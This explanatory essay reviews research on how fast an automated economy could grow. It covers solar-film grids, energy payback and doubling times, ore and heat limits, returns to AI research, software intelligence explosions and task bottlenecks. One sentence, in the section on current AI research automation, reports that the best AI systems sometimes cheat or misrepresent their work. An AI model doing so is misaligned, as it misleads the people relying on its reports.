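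In the fourth part of his series, Binder applies this test to the US data, assuming full automation, emergency hours and no facilities for people. Oil and gas extraction has a payback time of about 40 days, which by itself would allow growth of 900 percent a year. Solar power at current costs takes about 19 months, which caps growth at 64 percent. When the calculation includes every other industry, the whole economy can grow by at most 115 percent a year on today's fuels and 48 percent on solar power. Those rates correspond to doubling times of 7 and 17 months. (They appear to leave out construction delays, which would explain why 115 percent is higher than the 88 percent given earlier for similar assumptions.)

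Energy is the main constraint only in the solar economy. On today's fuels, making energy free would raise growth only from 115 to about 150 percent, because the economy would still have to make machine tools and steel. Solar power also needs more capital for batteries to supply electricity at night. Binder expects that an economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

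### A solar grid designed to reproduce quickly

Solar farms today last about 25 years, and most of the material in a panel serves to protect it for that long. Shorter-lived equipment suits a fast-growing economy better, so Binder sketches a system in which every part lasts one year. The panel is a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick, like the sheeting farmers lay over fields, and robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. The film contains two very thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly.

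A square metre of this solar film takes 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it receives about 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night. At 25 percent efficiency, and after a fifth of the output is lost to dust, heat and wiring, it delivers 40 watts. At that rate it generates as much energy as it took to make in a little more than a day.

The rest of the grid takes much more energy to build than the panels. If the grid stores power overnight and carries it 1,000 kilometres, building it takes about 900,000 joules per watt of average output. The grid therefore takes about 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days, to deliver as much energy as was used to build it. The panels account for 1.8 of those days, the batteries for 2.0, and the cables, converters and power lines for 6.6.

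A ten-day payback would allow the grid to double every week if factories were free. But the smelters and workshops that make the parts also take energy to build. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, has to run for 16 days before the energy that has gone into its metal equals the energy that went into the cell. In a slow economy this hardly matters, because the cell goes on working for years. In an economy that grows at a rate g per day, the average machine is only 1/g days old, so each tonne of metal has to bear a larger share of the cell's cost. Binder adds up 36 such processes and finds that

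payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × g

Growth cannot exceed 1 divided by the payback time, so the fastest rate satisfies 10.4g + 154g² = 1. The solution is 5.4 percent a day, a doubling time of 13 days. At that rate the payback time is nearly 19 days, and factories account for about 8 of those days. The table shows the results when the calculation also includes delays.

| What the calculation counts | Shortest doubling time |
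|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, wires and batteries | 7 days |
| The same, plus the time materials spend in processing | 9 days |
| Energy to make the grid and its factories, with no delays | 13 days |
| Grid and factories, with processing and construction delays | 16 days |
| The same, plus up to 12 days of waiting at each link in the supply chain | up to about a month |
| Grid and factories as capital-intensive as today's, with no delays | 32 days |

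Nobody has built this system, though some of its parts are in ordinary use.

| Part | What Binder assumes | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | Perovskite film that works outdoors for a year at 25 percent efficiency | Laboratory cells with 28 percent efficiency, but no production on this scale |
| Batteries | Iron-air cells, which store energy by turning rust back into iron, with a catalyst that lasts a year | Catalysts that have worked for hundreds of hours |
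| Power lines | Aluminium cables on steel towers | Standard equipment |
| Factories | Lightweight plants that are ready in two to five weeks | Most Chinese factories take 10 to 12 months |
| Installation | Robots that work around the clock | No robots that can do this work in general |

The boldest assumption is the construction times, which come from the AI model Claude, which also helped to design the grid and its factories. The result is less sensitive to them than one might expect. If every factory took a year to build, Binder's formula would give a doubling time of about seven weeks. The economy would then need to have many times more factories under construction than it had already built, but the grid could supply the energy to build them.

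These figures cover only the energy system. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could well limit growth more than energy does. If every other industry stayed as it is today, the economy would take five and a half months to double even with free energy. His calculation removes one reason to think an economy can't double in weeks, but reaching that speed would require equally drastic redesigns of its other industries.

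### Ores and fuels

Growth also uses up the best ores. When the share of metal in the ore halves, a mine has to process twice as much rock and needs roughly twice as much capital per tonne of metal. Copper is the most important case. Average copper ore contained about 2 percent metal in 1900, compared with about 0.5 percent now. Binder estimates that an economy five times the present size would have to mine ore containing 0.25 percent copper, with twice the present capital per tonne of metal. At ten times the present size, the ore would contain 0.15 percent and need 3.3 times the present capital per tonne. Below about 0.1 percent, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

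Industry would probably switch to aluminium before then, since it makes up 8 percent of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors with aluminium windings are about 30 percent larger. Iron, the main metal in a fast-growing economy, is so plentiful that even a tenfold expansion would raise the capital needed per tonne by at most 40 percent.

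Poorer metal ores lower Binder's growth rate only slightly, from 79 to about 77 percent a year over the first several doublings, because mining is about 1 percent of output.

This average could hide supply problems with metals that industry uses in small amounts. Dysprosium, which keeps the magnets in electric motors working at high temperatures, comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Magnets without rare metals are available but much weaker. Binder's solar film would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, five or six times humanity's present energy use. Seawater contains far more iodine than these reserves, and a film without caesium should be possible.

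Forethought argues that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or learned to mine poorer deposits. That record is reassuring about the long run, but engineers had decades to make those changes in an economy growing by a few percent a year. An economy that doubled every year would give them much less time.

Oil would run short first. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and that a fivefold expansion would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion. Cheap oil would be largely gone after about a fourfold expansion. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer. Companies can also turn coal and gas into liquid fuel, and some already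 do.

The climate sets a tighter limit on coal. After five doublings of energy use, an economy that ran entirely on coal would emit about 1,900 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, most of what humanity has emitted since 1850. Oil and gas also account for most of the fall from 79 to 70 percent in Binder's earlier allowance for depletion. Replacing fossil fuels with today's solar panels would cause a much larger fall, from 115 to 48 percent. Cheaper panels would therefore raise growth more than better mines would.

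### How many doublings fit on Earth

Humanity uses about 18 terawatts of power, less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Twelve doublings would multiply energy use by 4,096, and a thirteenth would take it above the total sunlight reaching the surface.

Space for panels would run out sooner. At 40 watts per square metre, Binder's film would produce about 6,000 terawatts if it covered all the land on Earth. That is about 330 times present energy use, or a little over eight doublings. Covering a tenth of the land would allow five doublings.

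| Limit | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Solar film on a tenth of all land | 33 | 5 |
| Heat from non-solar energy equal to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 60 | 6 |
| Solar film on all land | 330 | 8 |
| All sunlight that reaches the surface | 5,000 | 12 |
| All sunlight that reaches the planet | 8,600 | 13 |
| The Sun's entire output | 19 trillion | 44 |

The last two rows use figures from Nachtrieb and Smith's *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), which starts from a slightly higher estimate of present energy use. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* estimates that solar panels, crops, forests, wild plants and ocean plankton together capture about 0.5 percent of the sunlight absorbed at the surface. After five doublings, the machine economy would use more energy than they all capture.

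Fusion would remove the need for land, but heat would still limit energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, for about 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use. But nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so radiating 1 percent more heat requires a temperature rise of about a quarter of 1 percent, or 0.7 °C, before feedbacks such as melting ice. Six doublings of energy use would add that much heat, and three more would bring the warming to about 5 °C. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) puts the warming at about 50 °C if people generated as much non-solar energy as the sunlight Earth receives.

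Solar power largely avoids this problem because the ground would have turned most of the same sunlight into heat anyway. It does add some heat where dark panels cover bright desert.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth to the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew by 15 percent a year. Energy use would double about 14 times before that point. The 15 percent rate is a weak basis for a forecast because it comes from data centres, which used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Total energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1964. The calculation is more relevant to an economy of self-replicating factories, which could double 14 times in 14 years.

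The ceiling therefore limits the duration of rapid growth much more than its speed. At the historical pace, humanity would need about four centuries to use as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun. An economy that doubled every year would need 13 years, and one that doubled every two weeks would need six months. Growth would probably slow before reaching that level, because good sites for solar panels would become scarce and land would act as the fixed factor in the earlier growth formula.

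Even so, the room for expansion is large compared with what people might want for themselves. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take a little more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. Electric machines need about a third as much energy as the engines and boilers they replace, so switching to them could allow roughly one extra doubling of output from the same energy.

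Growth could continue in space. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture about 3,000-fold, and that collectors around the Sun could raise it another billionfold. That adds 30 doublings to the 11 or 12 available on Earth. Nothing in physics rules out such collectors. But nobody has built a factory in space that can make its own parts, so the payback times above are a poor guide to how fast industry could grow there.

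### Microbes and atom-by-atom manufacturing

Shulman cites microbes as evidence for rapid reproduction, and the fastest of them double every couple of hours, but they cannot generate electricity, hold up a building or send energy across a continent. Most of the ten-day payback time comes from wires, converters and batteries, which microbes don't need.

Forethought considers animals with brains a closer comparison, since machines that rebuild an economy would have to carry out complicated instructions. A fruit fly takes about a week to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population with enough food can double in about a day. A rat population takes about six weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of doubling in days or weeks on these animals.

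Animals are a poor model of self-replication because they eat food that other organisms have made. A self-replicating economy also has to build the systems that supply its energy and materials. A reader of a Forethought repost objected, however, that evolution may not have found the fastest possible replicator, so machines might replicate faster than animals. The reader is right on this point, because any upper limit on replication speed has to come from physics or engineering.

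The tiny machines in the last of Forethought's three stages would assemble products from atoms or molecules. They could reproduce quickly because small objects have more surface relative to their weight. A cube with sides a tenth as long has ten times as much surface per gram, so it can take in materials ten times faster per gram. Living cells show that molecular machinery can copy itself, but nobody has built an artificial version that could make a wide range of products.

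Tiny self-replicating machines would still need energy. Chemical bonds limit how much energy a battery can store, and making those bonds takes energy too. If the machines had to store power overnight and receive it from far away, Binder expects their economy to double in weeks, much like one with ordinary factories. If they used solar power where and when they collected it, making the solar film would take the most energy, and he cannot rule out doubling in several days.

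Forethought reaches a similar speed by extrapolating from past improvements in manufacturing. Davidson and Hadshar assume that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies. Since companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoids, production could grow a billionfold, or about 30 doublings. If robots became cheap enough that their growth rate doubled after every one to five of these doublings, an initial doubling time of one year would fall to a few days in the slowest case and a few hours in the middle one. In the fastest case it would fall below a second, which shows that the extrapolation is weak evidence.

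Counting doublings from today's few humanoid robots also exaggerates the room for improvement. The number of robots can double 30 times because hardly any exist, but the mines, steelworks and power plants behind them are already large. Using 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth would raise world energy use about 560-fold, which is only about nine doublings. If costs in those industries halved after every three doublings, they would halve three times, making the whole system eight times faster and cutting its doubling time from a year to about six weeks.

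## What self-improving research adds to self-replication

Doubling times of days or weeks depend on inventions that nobody has made yet. Factories that copy a fixed design never double any faster, but an automated economy could also use machines for research. Whether this would accelerate growth depends on how quickly inventions become harder to find and whether machines do production as well as research.

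### The research equation

Trammell and Korinek describe technological progress with an equation from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones:

growth rate of technology ∝ A^(−b) × (research effort)^l

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and A is the level of technology. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If b is 1, doubling A halves the growth that a given number of researchers produce. The exponent l measures how well researchers work in parallel. If l is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If l is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work.

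The ratio l/b is the returns to research, r, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1/3, cumulative research effort has to double three times, an eightfold increase, for technology to double once.

When AI does the research, this ratio determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose AI software improves until it needs half as much computing power for the same work. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is now proportional to A, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(l − b). If l is larger than b, the additional researchers outweigh the additional difficulty, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If l is smaller, each doubling takes longer.

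Suppose machines do all the research and the first doubling takes a year. With l = 1 and b = 0.5, r is 2 and ten doublings take a little over three years. With l = 0.5 and b = 1, r is 0.5 and ten doublings take 75 years. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

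### How researchers estimate the returns

Economists usually estimate the returns to research by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the effort that went into it. Under Moore's law, chip efficiency doubled about every 18 months, while the workforce in chip research took seven and a half years to double. Efficiency therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of the workforce, so the returns are about 5.

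For AI software, Trammell and Korinek rely on Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The computing needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than this rise in efficiency, so the returns are above one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a new estimate and compares it with earlier ones.

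| Technology | Returns to research | 95 or 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 | |
| Whole economy, adjusted for the falling average ability of researchers | about 3/5 | |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI models, mainly when running | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Chips | about 5 | |

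The figures for computer vision and language models come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three AI fields and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the fields, the range includes values below one.

The estimate for chips is too high if chipmakers benefited from research in other industries, because the headcount excludes those researchers. The software estimates come from years when AI companies were also buying far more chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that some of the apparent software progress may have depended on those chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal at large scale but relatively little at small scale. Returns with a fixed stock of chips would therefore be lower than the historical data suggest.

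Other problems could make the estimates too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by the number of people who published papers in a field, which may count too many people or too few. Most studies measure the computing needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing needed to run one. Most also leave out improvements that developers make after the initial training, so the true returns could be higher.

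It also matters whether research effort includes equipment. Cunningham and colleagues count both AI companies' staff and the chips they use for experiments. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which gives returns of 1, exactly on the boundary.

Even a reliable value of r would not be enough to predict how quickly progress speeds up, because that also depends on the sizes of l and b. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results and get l = 1.40 and b = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. But l = 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas growth models usually assume that some effort is wasted. If l and b were both half as large,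 r would be the same, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times faster.

### If people still do the production

Suppose machines take over all research but people are still needed to make goods. The number of machines available for research then grows only as fast as output, which is limited by technology and the number of workers. Growth accelerates only if r exceeds one, as in the software example. If r is 1/3, the economy-wide estimate, growth would fade with a constant population. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

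But that long run could be far away. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2 percent of US GDP, so companies could multiply automated researchers many times before they ran short of people to build chips. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect at least a temporary burst of progress. That burst could also lead to production being automated sooner, which would make the faster growth last.

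Returns to research might also be higher for AI systems than for people. A company can build one larger AI system instead of hiring more people, and that system might combine more existing ideas at once than a human brain can. This would raise l or lower b, so estimates of returns based on human research could be too low.

In some growth models, automating research may not raise growth at all, however capable the machines are, because an inventor earns a profit only until someone invents something better. If inventions came faster and faster, the time in which to recover their cost would shrink towards zero, and companies would stop paying for them. This argument is weaker for a government, or for one company that carries out a long series of improvements itself.

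### If machines do the production as well

Automating production weakens the condition considerably. Let α be the share of income that machines receive in production, and let x measure how strongly research effort depends on the stock of machines, K. Trammell and Korinek write

output ∝ A × K^α

growth rate of technology ∝ A^(−b) × K^x

If the stock of machines keeps pace with output, K ∝ A × K^α, so K ∝ A^(1/(1 − α)). Putting this into the second equation gives

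growth rate of technology ∝ A^(x/(1 − α) − b)

Growth accelerates if x/(1 − α) is greater than b. When machines do all the research, x equals l, and the condition becomes

machines' share of income > 1 − r

At r = 1/3, machines' share of income would have to exceed two thirds, compared with about one third today. At r = 3/5, a 40 percent share would be enough. This version assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between people and machines. If people are harder to replace, r still has to exceed one as long as production requires human labor.

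If l = 1 and b = 3, then r = 1/3. At machines' present share of one third, the exponent on A is 1.5 − 3, or −1.5, and each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate of technology by about 65 percent. If automation raises the share to 80 percent, the exponent is 5 − 3, or 2, and each doubling quadruples the growth rate. But an economy can meet the condition decades before anything dramatic happens. If technology starts out improving by 1 percent a year, it takes 37.5 years to double the first time and about nine years to double again, and the equation reaches infinity in year 50.

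When machines do all the production, growth accelerates at any positive value of r. If land receives 5 percent of income, r only has to exceed 0.05. Even the low estimate of r for the whole economy is well above 0.05.

The table shows how much research would add to the growth of factories that already double every year. It assumes that technology starts out improving by 1 percent a year, that a constant share of the machines does research, and that machines reproduce faster in proportion to every improvement. It also sets l at 1 and leaves out wear.

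| Returns to research | First five doublings | First ten doublings | Doubling time after the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed technology | 5 years | 10 years | 12 months |
| 1/3 | 4.6 years | 7.4 years | 4 months |
| 1 | 4.6 years | 6.7 years | 2 months |
| 5 | 4.5 years | 6.2 years | 1 month |

The first five doublings take almost as long with research as without it, because research effort has to grow a lot before a 1 percent rate of improvement becomes fast. The starting rate matters more than r. If AI had already raised that rate to 10 percent a year, ten doublings would take 5.3 years even at r = 1/3.

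Self-replication thus makes the exact returns to research, r, much less important. For software on a fixed stock of chips, progress fades if r is 0.9 and accelerates if it is 1.1. In an economy that can build its own workers, a fifteenfold difference in r changes the time for ten doublings by little more than a year. Sunlight at the Earth's surface allows only about twelve doublings of energy use, so replication would use up much of the possible growth before research made its largest contribution to speed.

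### Research in linked industries

Industries use each other's inventions, so a single value of r for each industry can miss an acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. This creates a technological feedback loop. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which run more AI researchers. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that it keeps accelerating, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

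A simplified case with two sectors shows why a little automation elsewhere can matter. The number of AI researchers depends on the efficiency of software multiplied by the efficiency of chips. If people and machines can replace each other in research with an elasticity of one, progress accelerates when

(software returns × automated share of software research) + (chip returns × automated share of chip research) > 1

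If software returns are 0.8, software progress alone fades, even with full automation. If machines also do 5 percent of chip research and its returns are 5, chip research adds 0.25. The total is then 1.05, so progress accelerates. This sum leaves out the time needed to manufacture and install the better chips, which could delay the effect by years.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. They assumed full automation of software research and 5 percent automation of research in other sectors. Within six years, the model reached a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite growth.

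The first assumption behind that date is its starting point. The six years begin when software research is fully automated, which no company has achieved, so this is not a forecast for 2032. The date also depends heavily on the assumed returns. In the one-sector calculation by Chan and colleagues, where software first doubles in 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after about 19 months if r is 1.4. If r were 1.07 and b were 1, it would take nearly eight years, and if r were below 1, it would never happen.

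The speed of further automation also matters. Davidson and colleagues find that tasks that resist automation do not prevent an explosion if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. The growth model cannot predict whether they will, because that depends on AI capabilities. In this framework, as in related models, adding researchers always speeds up progress, however many there already are.

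### A ceiling on parallel research

Philip Trammell, now at Epoch AI, disputes that last assumption. Two factories make twice as much as one, but two teams that write the same paper have produced only one useful paper. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually in several rounds.

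Better tools can raise the limit. An accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes to the factory at once, and software for coordinating AI agents lets one project use more of them. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and assumes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or these tools.

Growth after full automation depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they keep pace with research effort, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but it takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

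AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because copies of a model can share code and results directly. They can also become more intelligent, and they presumably won't leave to found competing companies. Trammell accepts that switching from people to machines could cause a large jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but points out that the number would still be finite. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did.

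Nobody knows which case applies, because researchers have barely studied the question. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring the group size at which additional agents stop helping.

Such a ceiling would limit a software explosion much more than it would limit growth through self-replication. If machines do all the production, output growth still accelerates when technology improves at a constant rate, as in the earlier example of machines that improve by 3 percent a year.

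### Chips and time for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold but the number of chips for experiments stayed the same, most of the researchers might have to wait for chips.

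Chan and colleagues report that a software explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion, which allows larger training runs that need larger experiments. However, researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI researchers might learn to do this better.

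Some algorithms also become useful only with more computing. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that progress in the first stage of training reduces computing needs 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once they needed more computing than the available chips could provide. But this pattern may exist partly because companies expected to have more chips every year and looked for methods that would use them. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had reason to look for methods that didn't need more.

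Training also takes time. The longest runs can last three months or more, which would allow about four generations of models a year if each generation needed a new run. Companies can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model after its initial training, though nobody knows how much a model can gain this way.

Self-replication would relieve some of these shortages. Factories that built more chips would provide more computing for experiments, and higher output would pay for it. A software explosion might therefore stall while limited to today's chips, then resume as chip production expanded. Its speed would then depend on factories and power plants.

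Testing is slower still in fields that deal with the physical world. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. For example, if AI instantly completed 90 percent of the work on a new drug, but the other 10 percent was a trial that took as long as before, the project would finish at most ten times faster. Chan and colleagues expect AI agents to get quick feedback on changes to AI software, but slower, noisier and more expensive feedback in biology. Progress could therefore be rapid in software but much slower in medicine or materials.

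### Better researchers and more researchers

The standard equation also implies that more researchers can substitute for better ones, so enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of computing yields on those tasks.

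If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but people still limit the speed of the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. With fixed chips and human staff, progress keeps accelerating only if the returns are above one for both efficiency and capability.

Tadepalli estimates capability using the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling would automate about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. After separating the effect of better software from that of more chips, Tadepalli puts the returns for capability at 3.45.

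The returns for efficiency are only 1.07, because research staff grew almost as fast as efficiency did. AI models became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff grew by a factor of about 2.4. In simulations that vary all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceed one in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the ranges come from sparse historical data. A more robust finding is that efficiency has the lower returns in 80 percent of cases. Better data on how quickly efficiency improves would remove almost half of the uncertainty about the outcome.

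The capability estimate is less certain than its distance from one suggests, because it assumes that METR's test tasks have the same spread of lengths as real AI research and that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of these could stop an explosion even if both returns were high. But it holds the number of chips constant, and more chips would allow more AI researchers to run, just as better efficiency does. An economy that kept building more chip factories could therefore keep accelerating with slower software progress than Tadepalli's model requires.

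### How much of AI research machines do now

AI companies have automated most of their coding but only part of their research. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic tracks such changes by sorting its research into 378 kinds of task and weighting each by the staff time it takes. It publishes only the totals, so outsiders cannot check which tasks remain to be automated.

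OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The best AI systems can now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days. But they sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails to solve some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

A company can also write far more code without making progress much faster. Cunningham and colleagues test whether the loop already sustains itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If returns to research are 1, the loop sustains itself only if a gain of that size also doubles research effort, which means about 15 percent more effort per point.

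Anthropic staff said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, this is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by a little less than half, which is too little to keep progress accelerating without more chips or staff. The survey figure is very likely too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. But the 9 percent is an average, and each new model seems to have helped researchers more than the last, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold for sustained acceleration.

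## What could hold growth down: unautomated work, demand and policy

AI companies can automate most of their coding without speeding up research nearly as much, because people still do other parts of the work. The same could happen to a whole economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of automation that has lasted at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to computer chips. In their model, output depends on many tasks, and machines take over more of them over time. If the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, those still done by people limit total output. For example, a hospital with unlimited scans and diagnoses still cannot treat more patients than its nurses can look after.

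### How high the ceiling is

Suppose all tasks are equally important and people do all of them at first. Machines then become unlimited in some of the tasks, and everyone moves to the rest. Output can rise to at most

(1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1 ÷ (1 − elasticity))

times its level without automation, where the elasticity measures how easily one task replaces another. If machines do 95 percent of tasks, the share left to people is one twentieth. At an elasticity of zero, tasks cannot replace one another at all, and the ceiling is 20, because each remaining task now has 20 times as many people. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 2 and the ceiling is 400, because the abundance of everything else partly makes up for the scarcity of what people do.

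| Share of tasks machines do | Ceiling at elasticity 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.3 if workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 80 percent | 5 | 10 | 25 | 2.0 |
| 95 percent | 20 | 72 | 400 | 3.6 |
| 99 percent | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 7.2 |

The last column shows why workers must be able to move to other tasks. If former accountants cannot become electricians or nurses, each remaining task has only the workers it had before. At an elasticity of zero, output would then not rise, no matter how many machines there were.

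In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) give an example in which displaced workers do not move into the remaining jobs. Machines do all cognitive work, which accounts for a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, GDP rises by less than 20 percent. By the same kind of calculation, GDP would rise by about 48 percent if the displaced workers doubled the workforce in the remaining jobs. If machines also became unlimited in the tasks they already do, as they might in a self-replicating economy, GDP would reach 3.2 times its original level.

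A ceiling limits how far output can rise, but the rise could still be fast. A 20-fold increase over 20 years is growth of 16 percent a year, and a 400-fold increase over the same period is 35 percent. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. The one-time 32-fold gain that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated for 90 percent automation fits the same formula, with an elasticity of about a third.

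The table also shows that most of the gain comes late in the process of automation. At an elasticity of 0.3, automating the first half of all tasks raises the ceiling 2.7-fold, but going from 95 to 99 percent of tasks raises it another tenfold. Jones therefore expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", his term for bottleneck tasks.

Epoch AI's *ai and explosive growth redux* reaches a different result with a simulation model called GATE. In that model, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent takes 50 to 70 percent automation. The speed of automation could explain part of the difference. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 30 percent of tasks allows output to double, and if it doubles in four years, it grows 19 percent a year. That growth would not last unless machines kept taking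 over new tasks.

### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti also try to measure how much automation has contributed to growth in US private business since 1950. Official statistics cover output, capital and labour but not which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each sector and judge which ones machines performed in each decade. Its answers imply that machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and have since taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining ones each year.

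A company replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost about the same, so the switch adds almost nothing to output at first. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had kept improving but companies had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

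Better machines on a fixed list of tasks would therefore have achieved very little, which strongly supports the idea of bottlenecks. The result also implies that growth depends on how quickly the list gets longer, and AI could change that pace.

The 87 percent figure is sensitive to its assumptions, however. It falls to 57 percent if the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum advantage over people shrinks to 0.1 percentage points a year, too little to support the conclusion. Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic".

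Business spending on computers provides firmer evidence for a low elasticity. The share of income that goes to computing equipment rose to about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers have become vastly more powerful. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share on it as it got cheaper. But these figures mostly predate the AI investment boom and cover computers that could not do most office work.

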